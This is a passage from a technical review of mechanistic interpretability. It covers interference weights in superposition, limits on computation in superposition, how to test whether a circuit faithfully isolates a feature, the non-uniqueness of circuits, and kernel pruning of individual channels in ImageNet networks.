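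For the pentagon, both definitions count every off-diagonal weight as interference. They can disagree when a useful weight is too small. If the ideal weight is 1 and the network has 0.9, the comparison with the larger network splits the weight into a real part of 1 and an interference part of −0.1. The deletion test counts the whole 0.9 as real, because deleting it would make the network perform worse.

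Neither definition is practical for a large model. Ten million features have a hundred trillion pairs, and each pair would need a weight to train or a deletion to test. Another problem is that the larger network might learn useful connections that the smaller network never had. Olah and colleagues therefore tried to identify real weights with measures that are easier to compute, such as a weight's size or its average contribution to the feature it feeds. These measures looked more promising for keeping most of the total benefit than for finding every useful weight.

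For another clue, Olah and colleagues trained the same network again from a different random start and plotted each virtual weight in one run against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The pentagon shows why. A second run might arrange the features in a different order around the circle, so that A and B are 144 degrees apart instead of 72. The weight between them would change from 0.31 to −0.81, while the weight from each feature to itself would still be 1.

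This matched a pattern in a real language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a one-layer transformer, then computed how each feature affects the scores of possible next tokens. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Some of its connections to tokens made sense and others didn't, and the connections in the two groups had overlapping ranges of strength.

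That overlap makes interference hard to remove. If every interference weight were smaller than every real one, a threshold would separate them. The copying network came close to this, so Olah and colleagues built a harder one, in which the intended circuit mixes features. It had 128 features in 16 dimensions, in eight separate blocks. Within each block, about a tenth of the intended weights were nonzero, with sizes between 0 and 1. In this network, the real and interference weights overlapped in size.

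They report that they had to search for settings that produced the overlap they wanted, since most gave something simpler, and that the overlap did not last when they trained the networks to the end. The toy model shows that superposition can produce the overlap seen in the language model, but it's weaker evidence that superposition did produce it there. They call the note very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, with low confidence in every claim.

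When we study what a network has learned, we would like to ignore interference weights, since they exist only for lack of space, but the network does use them when it runs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In the pentagon, we would wrongly predict from a diagram without interference weights that A and C both come through. Someone who wanted to make the network report B would need to know that they don't.

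### Sharing a weight without adding anything

It would be natural to think of a shared weight as a sum, with one part for each circuit that uses it. Olah and colleagues had assumed this in earlier work and now doubt that it always holds. Their counterexample takes two features that both have to be doubled and stores them in opposite directions on a line, as in h = x1 − x2. A single weight of 2 is enough:

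x1 = 3, x2 = 0: h = 3, doubled to 6, so x1 is read as 6
x1 = 0, x2 = 3: h = −3, doubled to −6, so x2 is read as 6

Each circuit on its own would need a weight of 2. If these weights added up, the network would have a weight of 4 and would quadruple both features. In this example, the shared weight is closer to the maximum of the two weights than to their sum.

We could say that both features here use one doubling circuit. Olah and colleagues accept that this description is tempting, but think it works less well when the features aren't exactly opposite, because their circuits then need partly different weights. Their example is a problem for methods that divide a network's weights into parameter components that must add up to the original weights.

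### A weight that only ever hurts

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They chose it because its inputs and outputs are tokens, whose meaning is known, so a badly chosen feature direction can't be the reason a connection from one token to another makes no sense.

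The residual stream has 256 dimensions. The direct path from the current token to the prediction turns the token into 256 numbers, then turns these into a score for each possible next token. That takes two matrices of 4,096 × 256, or about 2.1 million weights in total. The same path can be written as a connection from every token to every possible next token, which gives 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, virtual weights. As in the pentagon, these can't all be set independently, because they are all computed from the smaller set of weights.

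Turner and colleagues expanded the whole model in this way. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's error, so the expanded model still made the same predictions. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights, which connect tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores.

For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

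To judge weights like this, Turner and colleagues measured two things. The effectiveness of a weight is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. They estimated it from the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads to the score of one token, it comes to

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

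where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. For a source that is itself a token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise.

The factor p(1 − p) can make a large weight ineffective. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.2 and another 0.0001, the factor is 0.16 for the first and about 0.0001 for the second. Even if the second token's weight is twice as large, it is about 400 times less effective. Similarly, the other paths through the model lower the score of "utions" so much that its large weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and both follow "IN" in the training text.

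The helpfulness of a weight is the average rise in the loss when the weight is deleted, so a negative value means that the model would be better off without it. When the source token is present, deleting a weight w changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−w)))

plus w if the token it leads to is the correct next one. For a positive weight, the logarithm is always slightly negative, which is what the model saves by no longer raising the probability of a wrong token. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the extra w never applies, and deleting the weight can only help.

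The formula also suggests why training leaves such weights in place. With w = 2 and p = 0.001, deleting the weight lowers the loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss) each time the token is wrong and raises it by about 2 nats each time the token is right. The weight would therefore reduce the average loss if the token were correct more than about once in 2,300 times. "utions" is never correct, but the weight does so little harm that training does little to correct it, especially as any correction would have to change matrices that thousands of other connections share.

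### Size, effectiveness and helpfulness

The largest virtual weights are misleading for some features but not for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they connect it to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights improve the model's predictions. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, they connect it to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Across the model, Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every size.

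Large weights can also cancel. Another feature is active on newlines in blocks of program code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these are misleading because positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly offset each other. Together they never supply more than about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. Negative weights distinguish newlines from other whitespace. Attention raises the feature on both, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it off there. Sorting by effectiveness brought these negative weights to the top.

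Effectiveness indicates whether a weight is helpful or harmful better than size does, though imperfectly. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights couldn't be separated by effectiveness alone.

Turner and colleagues deleted weights, starting with the least effective. Deleting 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. These increases are small, since the trained model is about 4.9 nats better than random guessing. But the remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million connections, whereas the original model had 2.9 million parameters. When they kept only 1%, which is roughly the size of the original model, the predictions were much worse.

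A better way of choosing weights might not help much. Turner and colleagues tested 7,765 randomly chosen weights and found that 47.6% improved the predictions on average, while 12.7% had no effect. Tens of percent were helpful even when counting only the weights whose benefit was statistically clear. The researchers conclude that removing interference isn't enough to produce a sparse, readable model when the connections run between these particular tokens and features. They suspect that the same model would look sparser in a better set of features. Their transcoder still contained some polysemantic features, and the attention heads were probably polysemantic too.

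The figure of 47.6% probably overstates how many weights the model needs. If most weights were noise with tiny random effects, we would expect about half of them to help slightly by chance. In the same sample, the helpful weights' total benefit was about 13 times the harmful weights' total harm, and 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of that benefit. Keeping that many would leave about 8 million connections, which would be much easier to read. However, reaching 99% of the benefit would take 13.6% of the weights, and these totals come from deleting one weight at a time, which can mislead, as the pentagon shows. Deleting any one of its 0.31 weights has no net effect, but the constant of −0.31 is there only because of those weights. If they are all deleted and the constant stays, every feature comes through at 0.69, even where two neighbours used to come through at 1.

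One alternative is to describe the connections for a single input, as attribution graphs do, instead of finding ones that hold for every input. This avoids many interference weights because a connection from an inactive feature contributes nothing.

### How many computations fit into a network

Storing features in superposition is cheap. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so as long as few features are active at once, a layer can represent far more of them than it has neurons. It would be easy to assume that a network can also compute that many. Adler and Shavit proved that, for certain families of tasks, it can't. In their setting, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of

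n² / log n

features. This is close to the number of weights in a layer, which is n². Apart from the logarithm, doubling the width therefore makes room for about four times as many computed features.

The bound assumes that features are either present or absent and that only two inputs are active at a time. The network has a fixed number of layers, each with an n × n weight matrix, and stores every weight with a fixed number of bits. Each output is the AND of two inputs. The same architecture must be able to compute the outputs for any choice of pairs, in any order, by changing only its weights. It can be wrong on some inputs, as long as it is right on more than half.

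If no mistakes are allowed, the proof works by counting. Four inputs form six possible pairs, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to choose three different ANDs in order. Each choice is a different function and needs different weights, and it takes at least 7 bits to distinguish 120 possibilities. A related task is to copy 1,000 features to the next layer in any requested order. There are 1,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square weight matrix would need at least 33 neurons on each side.

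The argument relies on counting possible tasks, so it doesn't limit what one particular network can do. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair among m inputs. There are about m²/2 pairs, but they prove that about √m neurons are enough, up to powers of log m, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. This is well below what Adler and Shavit's bound would require for that many outputs. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results don't contradict each other, because the list of ANDs is fixed in advance and the weights don't have to encode which ones to compute.

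In their design, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so after a ReLU it is active only if at least two inputs in its subset are. To read off A AND B, we average the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are ten of these neurons, and one also has C in its subset. If only A and B are active, all ten output 1, and the average is 1. If only A and C are active, nine output 0 and the one with C outputs 1, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. Because each AND is spread over many neurons that are also used for other ANDs, deleting one neuron would slightly damage many results without destroying any of them.

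These results are about very large networks. In the simplest version of the design, for inputs that aren't in superposition, the required width grows only with the eighth power of log m, but Shi and colleagues calculate that this power alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide enough layers with random weights already make every AND readable. So being able to read a feature from a layer doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it.

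Trained networks sometimes find such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features separately. When they trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. It handled all 100 when they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. How much features share neurons therefore depends on the loss function as well as the number of features.

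Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* extended the idea from logical ANDs, which are very simple computations, to arbitrary small networks packed inside a large one, provided only a few are active at a time. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not neurons. Some of the mathematics turned out to be wrong because errors built up too quickly from layer to layer. The follow-up post *Circuits in Superposition 2* repaired the design and reached much the same conclusion, under the further assumptions that inactive small networks tolerate a little noise and that different small networks have unrelated weights.

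The repaired version also shows that the worst noise comes through the weights of inactive circuits. An inactive circuit's activations are zero, but its weights are still part of the large matrix. Signals from the active circuits leak into it, pass through its weights, and return to the active circuits in the next layer as noise. This noise grows with the total number of circuits in the network, even if the number active at any one time stays the same.

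Real networks would have to be fairly wide for superposition to let them hold more circuits. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the design on a network with weights set by hand. According to a comment on the post, the design works as long as T × (d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the large network. Without sharing, the network would have room for D/d circuits. At that threshold, superposition fits more circuits than this only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit.

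The noise that returns from inactive circuits first appears in the second layer. The toy models of Olah and colleagues and the transformer that Turner and colleagues studied have only one computational layer, so they don't show how interference builds up in a deeper network.

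## What would count as isolating a feature's computation

The network's features share so many neurons and weights that there may be none that serve only one feature. To isolate a feature's computation, it is more realistic to look for a simpler function that gives nearly the same values as f and computes them the way the network does.

The second condition is needed because the first is easy to meet. A small new network trained to imitate InceptionV1's car channel might work quite differently inside, even if its outputs matched perfectly. Hamblin and colleagues guard against this by either keeping each original weight or setting it to zero, and never retraining what is left. Their circuits are therefore part of the original network, but the network might still not rely on them. Removing the other parts changes the inputs to those that remain, which may then produce the right value through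 computations that matter little in the full network. Researchers call an account faithful if it computes its result the way the original does, though many test this only by comparing outputs.

To test a candidate, we have to decide which inputs it must get right, how to measure the match, and what to put in place of the parts we removed. We also have to decide what to conclude if several candidates pass.

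### Which inputs the account has to cover

For a single image, the template for its tile is an exact and simple account of f. It is harder to find one that covers all images. In the two-neuron layer, for example, h1 alone accounts for f on the image (3, 1) but not on (1, 3).

Hamblin and colleagues prune for one image, for a group of similar images, or for a random sample of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each category. Circuits pruned for a narrower set of images can be smaller.

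Collecting accounts of single inputs until they cover everything can fail to isolate a feature's computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits a network's weights into parameter components, describes an extreme case. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every input in the training data and chooses it to reproduce the network's output on that input. Each input then needs only one component, and every output matches perfectly. But the result is a lookup table, which could be built without looking inside the network and is useless for a new input.

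Accounts of real models can be nearly as narrow. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models riddles that take two steps. The answer to one is Scar, which the model has to reach through Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. For each riddle, Yavuz picked twelve neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the riddle's intermediate step. This made the models favor the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting the same neurons also worked on rephrasings of the riddle, but it had a much weaker effect on other riddles.

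A broad sample of inputs, by contrast, can hide rare failures. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the pentagon network with its interference weights removed but its constant kept matches the original exactly on 99.9% of inputs. The mismatches, such as when A and C are both active, barely affect an average.

### How to measure the match

Suppose a circuit outputs 0.5f + 3 instead of f:

| True value of f | Circuit's output |
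|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, because they lie on a straight line, but only one of the four values is right. Whether this matters depends on what we want to know. The circuit ranks images in the same order as the feature does, so it's a perfect guide to which images excite the feature most. Hamblin and colleagues define their goal as the smallest total absolute difference from f, but they report the absolute value of the correlation, on the grounds that anyone can recover the original values from the circuit's. (By this measure, a circuit that outputs −f is also perfect.)

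Later layers can't make that correction. A neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(f − 2.5) outputs 0 for an image without the feature. With the circuit's value of 3 in place of f, it outputs 0.5, so it would respond even when the feature is absent.

The absolute difference detects this error but can mislead when a feature is rare. If f is 10 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the others, a circuit that always outputs 0 has an average error of 0.1. A circuit that outputs f + 0.2 has an average error of 0.2, so it scores worse even though it distinguishes the one image where f is 10 from the rest and the other circuit does not.

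Researchers can also feed the circuit's value into the rest of the network and measure how much the final output changes, so that errors count only if they affect the prediction. But this test confuses the quality of the circuit with the importance of the feature. If later layers hardly use f, almost any circuit will pass. For a whole task, researchers usually score a circuit by how well it performs the task, but some pruned circuits score higher than the full network, which means they don't reproduce its behavior.

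The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind a much-studied task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and must supply the right name. Mahale ran the search with 15,840 combinations of published settings and summarized each resulting circuit in a short statement of which layers perform the task and how many parts are needed. Of the seven kinds of setting, the measure had the largest influence on that statement. Nearly every combination produced an acceptable circuit with one measure, while 78% produced none with another.

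### What to put in place of the removed parts

Removing a part of a network means giving it some other value, and zero is only the simplest choice. Suppose a part adds 4 to f for every image, so it carries no information about the image. Setting it to zero still lowers f by 4 each time, while setting it to its average leaves f unchanged.

Yavuz found neurons like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, and Yavuz measured the margin between the scores of the right and the wrong option. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while setting twelve random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model needed the neurons' output,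 but a constant would have worked just as well, so the 27% drop doesn't show that the neurons helped the model recall capitals.

Substituting a value from another input can also disrupt the answer without supplying anything relevant. In the riddles, overwriting the neurons with values from an unrelated riddle typically cut the margin by 85 to 92%. So part of the switch from Scar to Simba probably comes from losing the values that supported Scar, regardless of what the new values contribute about Simba.

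Researchers also differ in how much they remove. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLPs. Many researchers test such a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Keeping these extra connections made the circuits up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected ones.

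Parts that cancel each other cause a different problem. Suppose f is 2 for some image, and two of the parts that feed it contribute +5 and −5:

| What we remove | f |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2 |
| both parts | 2 |
| the +5 part | −3 |
| the −5 part | 7 |
| half of the +5 part | −0.5 |

If we remove everything outside a proposed circuit at once, both parts look unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter rule, which counts components as unnecessary only if we can remove any combination of them, wholly or partly, without changing the output. By this rule, both parts are necessary for this image.

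They want the stricter rule so that accounts of single inputs can be combined correctly. Suppose that for a second image the −5 part is inactive and f is 7. Under the looser rule, our account of the first image leaves out both cancelling parts, and our account of the second includes the +5 part. Each account is correct for its own image, but combined they give 7 for the first image instead of 2. Under the stricter rule, the first account includes both cancelling parts, so the combined account still gives 2 for that image. The stricter rule also excludes the lookup table, whose components work only when all the others are gone.

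Taken literally, however, the rule is too strict for a network with superposition. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 of noise to f at random. Together they usually shift f by only about 0.3. But if we remove all the circuits with negative noise and keep the rest, f rises by about 500 × 0.01 = 5. We would then have to count many inactive circuits as part of the computation.

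Bushnaq and colleagues would rather leave these circuits out. The damaging combination has to fit the noise on one particular input, so it is unlikely to arise when someone does something useful, such as removing the components that a model uses for biology. They therefore evaluate their own components by searching for the single combination that does the most damage across a whole batch of inputs. This search exposes flaws that affect many inputs and is mostly unaffected by chance patterns of noise. Their components withstand a short search of this kind but not a long one. They accept that the inactive circuits are slightly involved in the output, and say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand.

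### When several circuits pass

Even the strict rule can leave more than one answer. Let

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

where a and b are the values of two earlier parts, both equal to 1 for some image. Then f is 1. If we keep a, we can remove any amount of b without changing f, and if we keep b, we can do the same with a. One circuit contains a, the other contains b, and both pass.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the valid explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork, or circuit, on its own and found 85 that made no mistakes. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its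 activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. A group passed if swapping its values between inputs changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to fit the algorithms to the network, and both algorithms fitted perfectly.

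Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

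These counts would probably be lower under stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues used the looser rule, accepting a circuit if it gave the right answers with everything else removed at once. They also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But they report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

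The problem also occurs outside toy networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the name task, penalizing the reuse of connections from circuits they had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both did the task perfectly but shared only 96 connections. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Another circuit had only three connections, and Chen and colleagues could still find a good circuit after ruling out any one of them.

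The two large circuits are less independent than their small overlap suggests. Deleting the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, but the network then gets only 46% of the sentences right. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or some of the connections outside both circuits interfere.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was low and in 4 of the 13 where it was high, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results.

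Circuits also vary between networks that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that all learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried this information had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in the remaining one.

Two circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed even between repeated runs on the same kind of token. But connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections found with most kinds recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that extraction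 picks one of many equivalent versions of a single mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms there.

Mahale came to a different conclusion about the name task. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4% of their connections, and the circuits weren't functionally interchangeable. The most common result, from 41% of the circuits, was that the work happens in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, was that it happens in the late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs gave different results about the layers. These findings cover only one task in one model. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale also varied the measure and what replaced the removed parts, so some of the disagreement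 may come from testing different things about the network.

Most of this evidence is about a model's answers rather than the strength of a feature. The name task only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one, and many circuits might do that. Fewer circuits should match f closely on every image, though these studies don't show how many fewer.

Whether non-uniqueness defeats the aim depends on what the explanation is for. Mahale is concerned with the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems, which is of little use if a second analyst with the same tools would contradict it. Non-uniqueness is also a problem for anyone who wants to remove a feature, since deleting the circuit that contains a leaves f at 1 as long as b remains. Méloux and colleagues add that people often want an explanation to give them a sense of understanding, which a set of many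 incompatible explanations doesn't do.

Others think useful explanations don't have to be unique. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits they found as meaningful, as long as nobody presents one of them as the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions.

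*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers should state which explanations fit their evidence equally well. New kinds of test can then rule some of them out. The paper's example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In the example with a and b, we can't choose between the two circuits by removing one part at a time, but removing both shows that f needs at least one of them. We can then say that either part is enough, which describes f better than either circuit alone.

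## Pruning a network down to what one feature needs

Hamblin and colleagues looked for a small circuit that computes each feature, without assuming it was the only one. If training leaves a sparse circuit for each feature, as they hypothesised, we could delete most of F_l from f(x) = F_l(x) · f̂ without changing f much, and a person might be able to understand what remains.

They state the search as an optimisation problem. Given a feature f, a set of images and a budget of κ kernels, choose which kernels to keep so that the total

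Σ over images of |f(x) − f_kept(x)|

is as small as possible. Here f_kept(x) is the feature's value after setting every other kernel to zero, without retraining the rest. Engineers who prune a network to make it faster tend to remove whole channels, because that saves the most computing time. Hamblin and colleagues remove single kernels, because each kernel is one line in a circuit diagram.

Nobody can solve this problem by trying every choice of kernels, because there are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 from the 12,864 that precede one channel in AlexNet.

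### Scoring each kernel

The practical method is to give each kernel a score and keep the κ kernels with the highest scores. Such scores already existed in the engineering literature, where they estimate how much a network's loss would change without a given part. Hamblin and colleagues put f in place of the loss. The score they settled on, ActGrad, is

score = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

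where a is the value the kernel produces at one position, before the layer adds up the results from all its input channels. The gradient ∂f/∂a is the rate at which f changes as a changes. Multiplying this rate by a estimates how much f would change if a dropped to zero. A single backward pass through the network gives the rates for all the kernels at once.

The score depends on the image, so for a set of images they add up the scores. We can apply the same idea to the two neurons of the layer that computes f = (h1 + h2)/√2, where the rate is 1/√2 for both:

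| Image | Score of h1 | Score of h2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.12 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Total | 2.83 | 1.41 |

With room for only one neuron, we would keep h1. If we had scored only the image (1, 3), we would have kept h2.

These estimates are exact because nothing nonlinear follows the two neurons. If a ReLU follows them, the estimates can be badly wrong. Let f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a and b both equal to 0.8. The ReLU outputs 0, so f is 1 and small changes in a or b have no effect. Both parts therefore score 0, but removing them both drops f to 0.

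SNIP is a similar score that uses a kernel's weights instead of its output. It averages |w × ∂f/∂w| over the weights w in the kernel. The gradient for a weight adds up its effects at every position in the image, so positive and negative effects can cancel. If a kernel with a single weight contributes +2 to f at one position and −2 at another, its SNIP score is 0 and its ActGrad score is 2.

FORCE repeats SNIP in rounds, ten in these tests. Each round removes some kernels and then scores the rest again in the smaller network. In the example with a and b, if an early round removed only b, f would be 0.8, the ReLU would be on, and a would score 0.8 and be kept. Hamblin and colleagues also warn that pruning has already altered the feature that later rounds are meant to preserve.

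A baseline method scored each kernel by its magnitude, the average absolute value of its weights. This score doesn't depend on the images, and it depends on the feature only in that kernels with no path to the feature score zero.

### How small the circuits were

In 2022, Hamblin and colleagues tested the four scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They also tested a version of AlexNet that they had trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero. In each network, they picked 60 channels at random, spread from the third convolutional layer to the last, and scored the kernels on 2,000 photographs.

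They then pruned each channel's circuit to 13 sizes, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels with a route to the channel. They call this share "sparsity", but many others use that word for the share removed, so "kept fraction" is clearer. To measure how well each pruned circuit matched the original, they correlated the channel's values before and after pruning on the same 2,000 photographs.

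The three gradient scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places. All three beat magnitude, even in the AlexNet with the penalty, where small kernels should be the safest to remove. So a kernel can be large, and presumably useful to the network, but hardly matter to a particular channel.

Some channels' circuits could shrink much further than others. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network to a circuit for each of the 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of both AlexNets. In the version with the penalty, every channel's output still had a correlation above 0.99 with its original output when half the kernels were kept. When about a fifth or fewer were kept, the channels differed more, and some deteriorated quickly while others still matched well with 0.1% of the kernels.

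The result for half the kernels is less striking than it sounds, because the penalty had already pushed 18% to 46% of the kernels in each layer after the first close to zero. Many of the removed kernels were therefore doing almost nothing. That version also classified 53.0% of images correctly, compared with 56.6% for the original.

The smallest circuits often had no unbroken route left from the image to the channel. In this AlexNet, this happened to about 6% of circuits at a kept fraction of 1%, 30% at 0.5%, and 81% at 0.1%. Hamblin and colleagues counted the correlation of circuits without a route as zero.

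Channel 56 of AlexNet's third convolutional layer, conv3:56, is one case where pruning worked. It reduced the channel's 12,864 kernels to 13, about 0.1%, while keeping the channel's values highly correlated with the original ones. Thirteen kernels fit in one diagram that, unlike the car drawing, reaches back to the pixels. The diagram's thickest lines suggest that the channel mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its field of view.

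An image generated to excite the full channel looks more complicated than the dot. The image may be misleadingly complex, and the channel may mostly detect the dot. But the other kernels may handle patterns that are rare among 2,000 random photographs, in which case removing them would barely lower the correlation.

Changing how the scores are compared can also give a noticeably different circuit. Scores in some layers may be systematically higher than in others, so Hamblin and colleagues tried rescaling each layer's scores to the same range. For 20 channels pruned to a tenth of their kernels, pruning by the original scores kept nearly all the first-layer kernels, while pruning by the rescaled scores kept 35 to 60%. Rescaling improved the match for some channels and worsened it for others.

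### Directions that mix many channels

The equation for f covers any direction, but every feature in these tests was a single channel. The method would work unchanged on a direction from a sparse autoencoder, since it only needs a number whose gradient it can compute. The circuits would probably be larger, because a direction that mixes 100 channels has 100 times as many kernels leading directly into it as a single channel does, and each of those kernels also affects other directions.

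In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test on learned directions, using language models and tracing contributions instead of pruning. They trained linear probes, which are directions chosen so that their dot product with the residual stream separates, for example, toxic text from harmless text. They then replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and traced, for each text, which transcoder features contributed to the probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the model's next token.

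In the model Gemma-2-2B, deleting the features found only in the toxicity probe's set cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features found only in the next token's set changed that token every time but moved the toxicity score by only 0.7.

So a learned direction can depend on parts of a model that its immediate output doesn't need. The separation is only partial, because deleting the features that the two sets had in common lowered the toxicity score by 66. The separation was also weaker for a probe that detects true statements. Deleting that probe's own features lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the probe's features had almost no effect on its score. These deletions show that some parts are necessary, but pruning has to show that a small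 set of parts is enough.

Learned directions also seem to work better than neurons as the components of a circuit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) ran the same search over neurons and over sparse autoencoder features to find circuits behind an image transformer's score for a class. On a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 100 is the full model, circuits of features averaged 94.1 over a range of circuit sizes, and circuits of neurons averaged 61.4.

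### One channel, two circuits

Because the scores depend on the images, Hamblin and colleagues could also prune for one kind of image at a time. They used this to investigate why a polysemantic channel responds to seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The two might share a visual property that people overlook, in which case one computation would handle both. Or the channel might combine two separate computations, and pruning should then be able to keep one without the other.

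To find suitable channels, they collected the 300 image patches that excited each channel most and compared the whole layer's activation vectors for these patches. If the vectors fell into distinct clusters, the layer distinguished between groups of patches that all strongly excited the channel. One channel selected this way, conv5:9 in the AlexNet with the penalty, responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

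They pruned one circuit using only the terriers and another using only the cylinders, at 70 sizes from half the kernels down to 0.5%. Each circuit kept its response to its own images down to a small size, but its response to the other images broke down at a much larger size. So over a range of sizes, one circuit detects terriers but not cylinders, and the other does the reverse.

The two circuits' kernels mostly overlap in the first layer, which detects things like edges and small spots, and diverge in later layers. Overlap is the number of kernels in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

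Two pruned circuits might differ for reasons unrelated to image category. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split them randomly into two halves, and pruned a circuit for each half. These circuits overlapped heavily in every layer, and each worked as well on the other half as on its own. A second polysemantic channel, which responds to monkey faces and written text, also had different circuits for its two categories.

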